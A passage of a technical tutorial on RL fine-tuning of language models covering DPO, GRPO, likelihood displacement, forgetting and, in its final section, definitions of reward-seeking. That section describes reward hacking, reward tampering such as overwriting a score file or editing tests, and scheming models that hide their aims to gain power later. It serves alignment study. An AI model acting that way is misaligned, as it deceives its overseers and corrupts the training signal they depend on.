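$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,[\,\log \sigma(m)\,], \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

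The DPO loss is the ordinary loss for a binary classifier. Rafailov and colleagues call the quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ an implicit reward. They prove that for any reward function, there is a policy whose implicit reward equals it up to a term that depends only on the prompt, as long as the reference gives every response some probability. That term affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy, so replacing the reward with the implicit reward loses no generality.

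### The weight on a pair

The derivative of $\log \sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(-m)$, and the reference policy has no trainable parameters. A step that lowers the loss therefore follows

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\,\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\,\big].$$

The DPO update is a weighted log-likelihood update, with weight $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ on the preferred response and $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ on the rejected one, where $m$ is the implicit reward margin between them. The weight is larger in magnitude when the implicit reward favors the rejected response more strongly. At $\beta = 1$, the magnitude is 0.88 when the margin is −2, 0.50 when it is 0, and 0.12 when it is 2. Training starts with $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every pair begins with a weight of magnitude $\beta/2$. Rafailov and colleagues found that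 a version without the factor $\sigma(-m)$ could make the model degenerate.

Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, reads the same formula as REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 and an extra factor, $\sigma(-m)$. The label is then the true reward, since swapping the labels would reverse the direction of training. The extra factor works like a gradual version of PPO's clipping, because it shrinks the updates on pairs that the policy already separates well. Cai's reading is a reason to be careful with the term "implicit reward", which refers to a ratio between two models' probabilities. The derivation doesn't show that the network represents a reward internally.

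### When DPO reaches the same optimum

DPO arrives at $\pi^*$ only if the labels are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the comparisons between B and A favor B. The average push on their margin is then proportional to

$$q\,\sigma(-m) - (1-q)\,\sigma(m) = q - \sigma(m),$$

which is zero when $\sigma(m) = q$. With $q = 0.731$, training settles at a margin of 1, as it should. But if a program labels the pairs and always prefers the response that passes the tests, $q$ is 1 and no finite margin is enough. The loss keeps falling as A's probability goes to zero, *whatever the value of* $\beta$. A small dataset has the same effect, because a pair that only one person has judged has a $q$ of 0 or 1.

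People's preferences may also not fit any set of Bradley-Terry rewards. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO still has a unique optimum for a general table of preferences, but this optimum usually has no explicit formula.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) gives conditions under which DPO and the two-stage recipe reach the same policy. The reward model and the policy must be able to express the same reward functions, the network must be able to represent the optimum, and both methods must optimize exactly. The result holds for any number of comparisons, because the reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO. Both methods therefore inherit the same errors, and the theorem doesn't imply that either recovers what people actually prefer.

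Even with a shared optimum, the methods approach it differently:

| Method | Responses | Feedback | What training minimizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWR | A batch from earlier policies | A score for each | $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta)$ |
| Policy gradient with a KL penalty | Fresh samples from the current policy | A score for each | $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi^*)$ |
| DPO | Fixed pairs from any source | Which of two is better | Classification loss on the pairs |

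If the network can't represent $\pi^*$, minimizing the two divergences leads to different policies. The divergence AWR minimizes is large when the policy almost never produces a response that $\pi^*$ often produces, while the one the penalized policy gradient minimizes is large when the policy often produces a response that $\pi^*$ almost never produces.

AWR and DPO also treat responses missing from the data differently. A full AWR fit to a batch with no C sets C's probability to zero, while DPO on comparisons of A and B alone puts no constraint on C. If each response has its own score and 73.1 percent of labels favor B, DPO training raises B's score by 0.5 and lowers A's by 0.5. The final probabilities are 0.277 for A and 0.677 for B, and C falls from 0.05 to 0.046 instead of rising to 0.073.

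Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO by training GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Over 22 runs of several methods, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods have the same objective, so the gap must come from how well they optimize it. On a summarization task with a 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO's. In later academic, industry and open-source tests, however, methods that train on fresh samples, as PPO does, have consistently beaten purely offline ones such as DPO, according to Swamy and colleagues.

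### The optimum as a posterior

In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* is a distribution over possibilities before some evidence arrives, and the *posterior* is the distribution afterwards. Each possibility's posterior probability is its prior probability times how likely it makes the evidence, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula for $\pi^*$ has this form, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood of the evidence.

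We can read $e^{r/\beta}$ as a probability only if it does not exceed 1. In the example, subtracting 1 from every reward ensures this without changing the optimum. The evidence is then an event, approval, that always follows B and C and follows A with probability $e^{-1} = 0.368$. Given approval, the probability that the response was A is $0.184/(0.184 + 0.5) = 0.269$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of approval after A does too, and the posterior approaches the old policy with its failures removed, which is the result of perfect filtering.

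A program can also sample from a posterior without any training. It could draw responses from the untrained model, always keep B and C, and keep A 36.8 percent of the time. The responses it kept would follow $\pi^*$ exactly. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat fine-tuning and filtering at the time of use as two ways of approximating the same target. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) builds on the identity to simulate reinforcement learning for agents treated as black boxes.

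Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*, and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration. In the example, the last three policies in the first table would all be optimal, so a 9-to-1 split between B and C would score no better than a policy that always reasons about the grader. If C earned 1.01 and B earned 1, the only optimal policy would be to produce C every time. With the penalty at $\beta = 1$, the same difference would lower the ratio of B to C only from 9 to 8.91.

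Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximizing reward without the KL penalty leads to degenerate text, while other methods that minimize a divergence work well but aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning. Their argument applies to training run to convergence, and real runs stop much earlier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that adding an explicit penalty often made little difference compared with stopping training once the policy had moved a set distance from the original model.

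Stopping early doesn't produce the posterior either. The unpenalized policy gradient raised the ratio of B to C from 9 to 11 in one step. A penalized run starts with the same step, since the penalty has no gradient at the reference policy, but with enough training the ratio would return to 9. The Bayesian reading therefore describes the policy that a penalized run converges toward, and only approximately describes the policy before then. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that this reading doesn't yet explain the empirical finding that expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

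### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends on the gap between the log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a drop in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. It can happen in a network, where responses share parameters, but not in the example with separate scores, where raising B's score and lowering A's always makes B more probable.

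A model with one parameter is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, No, Never and Yes, with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. Raising the parameter $h$ by 1 changes the score of No by −1, of Never by −2 and of Yes by +1. The training data contain one pair, in which No is preferred to Never. The only way to widen the gap between them is to raise $h$:

| $h$ | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss at $\beta = 1$ |
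|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

The loss improves at every step while the model moves toward the opposite answer, Yes. Nothing in the data counteracts this, because Yes never appears in a pair. By contrast, if No had a reward of 1 and the other answers 0, the exact policy gradient would be zero at the start. If $h$ rose, the gradient would push it back down, because more of the fresh samples would be Yes.

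Razin and colleagues observed the same pattern in real models. They trained three models, each on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but harmless variants such as lowercase "yes" gained the probability it lost. They attribute the effect to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations.

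Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss. Taking the pairs from the model's own samples doesn't by itself prevent displacement, since their analysis also covers that case.

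### Fresh pairs and the link to GRPO

Rafailov and colleagues outline DPO with both responses sampled from the reference policy, but they note that developers would rather reuse public datasets, whose responses often come from other models. For such datasets, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data. On-policy DPO instead samples new pairs from the current policy during training.

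With a grader that marks responses right or wrong, on-policy DPO turns out to be very close to the policy gradient. Let $p$ be the pass rate, and let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the average log-likelihood gradients of correct and incorrect responses. Then $\nabla_\theta\, p = p\,g^+$ and $-\nabla_\theta\, p = (1-p)\,g^-$, so

$$g^+ - g^- = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p(1-p)}.$$

Two fresh samples differ in correctness with probability $2p(1-p)$. If the reference is reset to the current policy before each step, every such pair has weight $\beta/2$, and the expected update is

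$$2p(1-p) \times \frac{\beta}{2}\,(g^+ - g^-) = \beta\, \nabla_\theta\, p.$$

This is the plain policy gradient multiplied by $\beta$. The two no longer match if developers keep sampling until every prompt has exactly one correct and one incorrect response. The factor $2p(1-p)$ then drops out and training maximizes the log-odds of success, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which puts extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts. With a fixed reference, the weights also change as the policy changes.

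Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, connect DPO to GRPO, and their subtitle announces that "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO". Their result assumes rewards of 0 and 1 and leaves out GRPO's KL term. If a fraction $\hat{p}$ of a group is correct, the advantages are $\sqrt{(1-\hat{p})/\hat{p}}$ for correct responses and $-\sqrt{\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})}$ for incorrect ones. Before any clipping, and ignoring the division by response length, the group's gradient is

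$$\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}\;\big(\bar{g}^+ - \bar{g}^-\big),$$

where the bars mark averages over the group. Like DPO's gradient, it is a positive weight times the difference between good and bad responses. The two can even coincide. The first DPO step on a single pair of B and A at $\beta = 1$ changes the scores exactly as the earlier GRPO group of four A's and four B's did.

After that step they diverge, because DPO's weight shrinks as the policy comes to favor the preferred response more strongly than the reference does, whereas GRPO's weight depends on the mix of successes and failures in a new group. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) describes the relationship more precisely than Wu and colleagues' subtitle does, as an equivalence "up to positive weighting" for unclipped updates on whole responses. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) also rewrites GRPO as a sum over all pairs of correct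 and incorrect responses.

Positive weights can still change the objective, as they did for rejection sampling and REINFORCE. Any policy that always passes is optimal for GRPO without its KL term, while DPO's optimum depends on the reference policy and the labels. Wu and colleagues' definition of a contrastive method is broad enough to include a policy gradient with rewards of ±1. Their result therefore shows that GRPO and DPO share a form of update, but not that they share an optimum or a source of data.

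They tested their view's prediction that GRPO should work with only two samples per prompt. On mathematics problems with three small models, groups of two retained 98.1 percent of the average performance of groups of 16, using one eighth of the samples and 21 percent of the training time. The drop in performance was uneven. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.8 on a set of competition problems with groups of two, compared with 69.7 with groups of 16.

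The experiment is good evidence that GRPO doesn't need large groups, but weaker evidence that it has a special connection to DPO. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 if the responses differ in correctness and 0 otherwise, and the expected update is exactly $\nabla_\theta\, p$. Two-sample GRPO is therefore REINFORCE with less noise, which would explain its success as well as a connection to DPO would.

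## Where the equivalences stop

Reinforcement learning and weighted supervised learning match in several ways, some much weaker than others. Two methods may have the same gradient at a particular policy, so they take the same small step from it. One method's objective may be a lower bound on the other's. Two methods may share an optimum under ideal conditions but approach it differently, or their formulas may only look similar.

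| Pair | Strength of the link | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient and RWR | Same gradient at one point | Plain rewards, first step on fresh samples |
| Policy gradient and pooled fine-tuning on correct samples | Same gradient at one point, up to a constant | Rewards of 0 and 1, fresh samples |
| Policy gradient and on-policy DPO | Same gradient at one point, up to a constant | Right-or-wrong grader, reference reset before each step |
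| Expected reward and the objective of RWR or filtering | Lower bound | No negative weights, exact averages over the old policy's samples |
| REINFORCE, rejection sampling and GRPO | Same optimal pass rates | No KL penalty, policy able to solve every prompt |
| KL-penalized policy gradient and AWR | Same optimum | Samples from the reference policy, policy able to be any distribution |
| Reward model plus reinforcement learning, and DPO | Same optimum | Matching reward functions, exact optimization |
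| GRPO and DPO on fixed pairs | Resemblance | Both raise good responses and lower bad ones |
| Policy gradient and supervised fine-tuning on outside answers | Resemblance | Both follow weighted log-likelihood gradients |

A shared gradient lets us predict the next small step, but not later ones. In the programming example, where B solves the task directly and C reasons about the grader first, the policy gradient and RWR start out identically. But small, exact policy-gradient steps raise the ratio of B to C from 9 to about 25 by the time the pass rate reaches 90 percent, and about 80 by 99 percent. A full RWR fit leaves the ratio at 9.

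If a policy improves on a lower bound, it earns more reward on average than the old policy, but the bound guarantees nothing else about its behavior. A shared optimum shows where training would end if it ran to completion, but it is a poor guide to runs that stop early. A resemblance alone supports no prediction, though it may suggest an experiment.

### Fresh samples and fixed data

A fixed dataset gives supervised learning a fixed target, while in reinforcement learning each update changes the target.

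Suppose a policy solves a hard prompt once in a thousand attempts. Eight samples include a correct one 0.8 percent of the time, so a dataset collected at the start will probably have no solution to that prompt. If training on related prompts raises the pass rate to 5 percent, eight new samples include a solution 34 percent of the time. The model can therefore learn things from later batches that it could not learn from the first. This applies to unwanted behavior too. If a trick that fools the grader becomes more common, later batches contain more examples of it.

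However, a model learns nothing from its own fresh samples unless they are graded. Swamy and colleagues prove this for a version of SPIN, a method that trains a model to favor human demonstrations over its own latest samples. If the loss is linear, the expected update is exactly that of supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations. The model's own samples contribute nothing to the expected update because their log-likelihood gradients average to zero, which is also why a baseline doesn't change the expected policy gradient.

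### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

The comparison also works in reverse. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite supervised fine-tuning on outside answers as a policy gradient. If $y^*$ is the supplied answer, then

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right],$$

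where $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 if the sample matches the supplied answer exactly and 0 otherwise. Only one term of the average survives, and in that term the chance of drawing $y^*$ cancels the division. Supervised fine-tuning therefore acts like a policy gradient with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^*)$ for reproducing the supplied answer and 0 for everything else.

The implied reward is 2.2 if the supplied answer is B, which the model produces with probability 0.45, and 20 if it is C, which the model produces with probability 0.05. In either case the other answer gets no reward, although it also passes the tests.

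Wu and colleagues attribute supervised fine-tuning's weaker generalization to the inverse probability, which produces very large gradients on answers to which the model assigns low probability. The identity is exact, but the implied reward falls as the model learns, so it isn't a reward in the usual sense. A more familiar description is that supervised fine-tuning maximizes the logarithm of the pass rate for a grader that accepts a single answer. But the updates still differ in size. One supervised step on C raises C's score by 0.95, while the expected policy-gradient step for a grader that accepts only C raises it by 0.0475, a twentieth as much.

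Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's weight by the probability the model currently gives it. They trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.9 before training, 18.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6 after DFT. On olympiad problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered that model's score from 15.9 to 12.6, while DFT raised it to 27.1. DFT raised the average scores of the three math-specialized models by 15 to 16 points and those of the two general models by 3.5 and 10. Because DFT gives the least weight to tokens the model rates as improbable, it probably works best when the model can nearly do the task already.

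### Negative weights

Log-likelihood can't exceed zero, but it can fall without limit. Suppose half the samples in a fixed dataset are the failing response A, each with a weight of −1. Cutting A's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million improves the objective by 3.45, and every further thousandfold cut adds another 3.45.

With fresh samples, this pressure fades as A becomes rarer. Once A's probability is 0.001, about one sample in a thousand is an A, so the expected push on its score is about −0.001. On the fixed dataset, the push is still about −0.5.

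The probability taken from A goes to the other responses. Suppose a policy gives 0.50 to A, 0.20 to the correct response B and 0.30 to D, another failure that isn't in the batch. One step of size 1 with weight −1 on A changes these to 0.318, 0.256 and 0.425. D gains more than B because it was more likely to begin with. Training on new batches would soon sample D and penalize it, but training on a fixed dataset without D never would. In a real network, the probability can also go to less obvious responses, as in likelihood displacement.

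*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes experiments that trained Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, using 16 solutions per problem sampled once from the original model, with rewards of +1 and −1. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, then degraded it so badly that most of its outputs lacked even the phrase meant to introduce the answer. PPO made little progress because most samples soon left its clipping range.

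The paper's own method keeps the full weight on successes but multiplies each failure's weight by the probability ratio, capped at 1. The pressure on A then fades as A becomes rare, much as it would with fresh samples, and the objective has an upper limit. This method did substantially better than training on successes alone, and it worked best when failures carried 80 to 90 percent of the total weight, so using failures wasn't the problem with plain REINFORCE.

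With fresh samples, a model can learn even from failures alone. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight fresh responses per prompt. One version learned only from correct responses and another only from incorrect ones. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

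| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training on failures alone nearly matched GRPO on single attempts and lost nothing at 256. Training on successes alone reduced the range of problems the model could solve with many attempts, and its entropy fell quickly. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 53.3 and 46.7 percent differ by two problems.)

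The two versions have the same expected gradient because it depends only on the difference between the weights for correct and incorrect samples. Their individual updates still differ. In the programming example, reinforcing a sampled B lowers C's score, while penalizing a sampled A raises the scores of both B and C. C's score rises by 0.025 on average in both versions, but the variance of its single-sample update is 73 times larger when training uses only successes. This makes rare correct responses more likely to disappear by chance. Zhu and colleagues also made several updates per batch, which the argument from expected gradients doesn't cover.

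Their explanation is that penalizing a mistake shifts probability toward other outputs that were already likely under the model, and that the updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. This depends on the model having good alternatives. They recommend the approach for models with strong prior knowledge, such as the Qwen family.

### Checking and generating

The theorem that DPO and the two-stage recipe share an optimum makes the success of online methods puzzling. The reward model's labels on fresh samples can't contain any information about people's preferences that wasn't in the comparisons DPO already uses. (A program that runs tests is different, because each sample it grades is new evidence.)

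Swamy and colleagues looked for the cause using the Pythia family of models and a summarization task. They used the DPO loss with the same settings for both kinds of training, so that only the data differed. The offline version used the original human comparisons. The online version drew 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model and trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training led by 10 to 12 points in win rate, and the lead stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of data. They then considered five explanations:

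| Proposed explanation | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the current policy are more informative | An argument from information theory | The reward model's labels add no new information about preferences |
| Offline training stays less close to the reference policy | Both versions used the same regularizer | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimization easier | Nearly three times as many prompts for online training | Almost no improvement |
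| Reward models make better use of varied data | All comparisons came from one policy | Online training still improved on the offline result |
| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses | Tests on held-out comparisons and on choosing the best of several samples | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar data, which this explanation leaves unexplained |

The remaining explanation is that checking a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to check well from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn to write well. Reinforcement learning against the checker only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple checker, while DPO searches among all policies.

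If this explanation is right, the gap should vanish when checking is as hard as writing. To test this, they asked for two-word summaries, which are easy to write, and online training gained at most about one point. They also replaced human preferences with a score for overlap with a reference summary, and online training gained nothing. Scoring a summary this way requires the reference, and a model that had the reference could write it out.

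Both results fit this explanation, although two-word summaries may also leave less room for any method to improve. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against it. If it is right, two methods with the same optimum can differ because one is easier to learn from limited data.

### Forgetting and distance from the original model

Training a model on a new task can damage its older abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the forgetting caused by supervised fine-tuning and by GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on unrelated tasks. GRPO, without a KL penalty, improved the new skill and left the old ones nearly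 intact. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

"RL's Razor" reports that forgetting was predicted by the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task's prompts. The main evidence comes from a small image classifier trained to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies were perfect. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method was used. Measures of how much the weights changed explained between 34 and 58 percent. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71 percent.

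The task was also small enough to calculate the perfect policy closest to the original. Supervised fine-tuning on labels from that policy caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So supervised learning can preserve old abilities if the supplied answers are close enough to those the model would have given.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the advantage of reinforcement learning with a theorem that, among all policies that always succeed, the policy gradient converges to the one with the smallest divergence from its starting point. The proof alternates between projections that are each carried to completion, as in a finished RWR fit. Ordinary gradient steps may end at a different policy. In the programming example, the closest successful policy keeps B and C at 9 to 1, while the policy gradient drifts toward B alone. B alone is far closer to the starting policy than C alone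 is, so the policy gradient still tends toward nearby solutions, even though the theorem doesn't strictly apply to its steps.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) supports the general pattern but gives reason to doubt that distance explains it. The paper tested Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on general-knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning raised its target score by 11.1 points and lowered its score on other tasks by 38.5, while GRPO raised the target score by 14.6 with no loss on other tasks. But the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and of two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the one that moved the model further sometimes caused less forgetting.

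Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report that reinforcement learning preserved more old abilities than supervised fine-tuning despite a larger divergence. This is weak evidence against the distance account, because they measured the divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one. They also studied only one 3-billion-parameter model and started reinforcement learning from its fine-tuned version.

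Two 2026 papers suggest more specific causes of forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* traces it to tokens where the model confidently predicts something other than the supplied answer. DFT would give these tokens the least weight. Leaving them out of training nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin et al., 2026) analyzes a simple classifier that can express the same answer in several ways, such as "4" and "four". Supervised fine-tuning and the policy gradient both push it in the same direction, toward the right answer. But supervised fine-tuning also teaches it the teacher's preferred wording, and the paper proves that this alone can cause errors on an earlier task, even if every demonstration is correct. An exact policy gradient doesn't teach a preferred wording if the classifier starts without one. Real models do start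 with preferences, though, and the policy gradient can strengthen them, as it does with B over C.

The size of the gap is also in dispute. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), subtitled "SFT Forgets Far Less than You Think", argues that fair comparisons must tune every method for both the new skill and the old ones. It cites evidence that smaller learning rates can reduce forgetting without hurting the new skill. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a smaller rate reduced forgetting, but the model learned less of the new task. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at some of its own training prompts while it improves on others. In mathematics, these losses increasingly offset the gains.

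The evidence for the role of fresh data is stronger. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the science questions, and forgetting depended much more on whether a method's samples were fresh than on whether it used failures. GRPO and a version of REINFORCE that uses only correct samples caused little forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, a relative of DPO that they trained on fixed pairs, caused more.

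Chen and colleagues tested whether supervised fine-tuning depends on when the training answers are drawn. They had each model generate answers, then trained it on the correct ones. In theory these answers are the nearest possible target, since removing a policy's failures gives the closest policy that always succeeds. Yet when they drew the answers only once, before training, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after learning to answer general-knowledge questions. With at most five answers per prompt, it may have memorized those answers instead of learning the distribution they came from. In tests on two Qwen models, drawing new answers at the start of each epoch largely prevented the forgetting, and accuracy on the target task matched or exceeded that of fine-tuning on a larger model's answers. Both methods used the log-likelihood of correct answers as the loss, with a weight of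 one for each answer, so the loss formula alone doesn't determine what a model learns.

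## What reward-seeking means and how it differs from a habit

Neither the formula for the loss nor the amount of reward a model earns determines what the model has learned. A reward-seeker and a model with good habits can earn the same reward, so a definition of reward-seeking has to describe how the two would behave differently if circumstances changed.

### A definition through beliefs

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has an internal representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what earns that grader's approval. They measure reward-seeking by how strongly those beliefs cause the behavior. Suppose a model can write a program in two equally good styles, $f$ and $g$. Its reward-seeking on some set of tasks is then roughly

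$$S = P(f \mid \text{believes the grader rewards } f) - P(f \mid \text{believes the grader rewards } g).$$

An experimenter changes the belief and keeps everything else the same, including what the model believes users want. If the model writes $f$ 90 percent of the time under one belief and 20 percent under the other, $S$ is 0.7. If it writes $f$ 60 percent of the time under both, $S$ is zero, however much reward it earns.

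Under this definition, a model can be more or less reward-seeking, and it doesn't have to succeed at getting reward. A reward-seeker can be wrong about what the grader rewards, and may get less reward than a model that never thinks about graders. Højmark and colleagues use "grader" more broadly than most earlier writers, to include the graders of later evaluations and the monitors that watch a deployed model.

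"Reward" can also refer to several things that usually go together. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from an AI safety group, distinguishes an AI that pursues reward on the whole training episode from one that pursues only the rewards that follow its current action. The two behave identically when the only reward comes at the end of a response. A third kind of AI pursues influence over how the AI behaves once deployed, and would give up reward to keep that influence.

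### Reward as an end, as a means, and only in some contexts

A *terminal* reward-seeker treats reward or approval as an end in itself. An *instrumental* one seeks approval as a means to something else, such as protecting its goals from further training. The definition covers both because both respond to beliefs about the grader while it is watching. A model can also have both motives. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, compares this to an employee who enjoys good performance reviews but also wants to be paid and keep the job.

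Carlsmith describes an "honest test" that could distinguish a model that cares only about reward on the current episode from one that seeks reward in order to gain power later. Developers openly make the model a genuine offer of high reward for bad behavior. The first kind of model should accept, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterwards. The second has a reason to decline, so that it can keep its aims hidden. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and Redwood Research points out that it might well suspect a trick.

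Reward-seeking can also be strong in one context and absent in another. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that relies on rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat, but reasons about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training. Coding tasks often contain clear clues about grading, such as unit tests, so thoughts about the grader are more likely to come up there and to lead to higher reward. Training can then reinforce those thoughts in coding without reinforcing them in chat. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions a model from Anthropic researchers that was inclined to cheat for reward in coding but behaved well in chat.

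A single score for a whole model can therefore mislead. If $S$ is 0.8 on coding tasks and 0.05 in chat, the average is 0.43 when half the tasks are coding and 0.13 when a tenth are. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified set of inputs.

### Turner's reward optimizer

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that earns a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the task done over the task done without reward. For example, a reward optimizer whose task is to eat pizza would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting the reward. This definition is stricter than Højmark and colleagues' about what the agent must be willing to give up, but looser in that it doesn't require the agent to represent reward or search for ways to get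 it.

Neither definition implies the other. For example, a coding model might always finish the user's task but choose between loops and list comprehensions (two ways of building a list in Python) based on which it thinks the grader will score higher. This model is a reward-seeker because its choices follow its beliefs about the grader, but it isn't a reward optimizer because it would never leave the task undone to get reward.

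Suppose a model happened to overwrite a file called `score` early in training and received full reward. After many repetitions, it overwrites any such file it finds and skips the task. It reliably chooses reward over the work on these tasks, so it fits Turner's definition. But it would still overwrite the file if it learned that the file no longer affected its reward, so it isn't a reward-seeker.

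The second example depends on how varied the choices are. If reward came from a file in some tasks, a human rating in others and a web form in others, a single routine would soon fail. An agent that reliably chose reward across all these tasks, including unfamiliar ones, would probably need something that works like a belief about where reward comes from.

### Gaming, tampering and proxies

*Specification gaming* means earning reward through a solution the designers didn't intend. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled endlessly, hitting targets for points, instead of finishing the race. *Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that produces the reward, for instance by rewriting the reward function so that it always returns the highest value. Editing the unit tests is a borderline case, because the tests are both files in the task and part of the grader.

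"Gaming" and "tampering" describe what a model does, whatever its motive. Højmark and colleagues don't count the boat agent as a reward-seeker because it knew nothing about graders. They also note that a coding model could learn the narrow trick of marking difficult tests to be skipped, without having any general drive toward reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker may never game or tamper if its grader is good and it has no opportunity to cheat. The popular term "reward hacking" covers both behaviors, and people often take it to imply a motive.

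A *proxy* is something that usually accompanies reward, such as passing the tests. A model can pursue a proxy so flexibly and skillfully that it closely resembles a reward-seeker. A proxy-seeker and a reward-seeker behave differently when the proxy no longer accompanies reward. For example, the model might come to believe that the grader has stopped running the tests and now rewards only short programs, while the user still wants a program that works.

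| What drives the model | What it does with the new belief |
|---|---|
| Solving the user's problem | Writes a working program of whatever length |
| Making the tests pass | Makes the tests pass, by cheating if necessary |
| A routine of skipping difficult tests | Skips them as before |
| Reward | Writes a short program, whether or not it works |

Some proxies are effects of the reward. *The behavioral selection model* considers an AI that pursues the reward number stored in the log files. As long as the AI can't edit the logs, its best strategy is to pass the tests, and it looks like any other successful model. Once it can edit them, it may raise the logged number without changing the reward that training uses.

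### What counts as a habit

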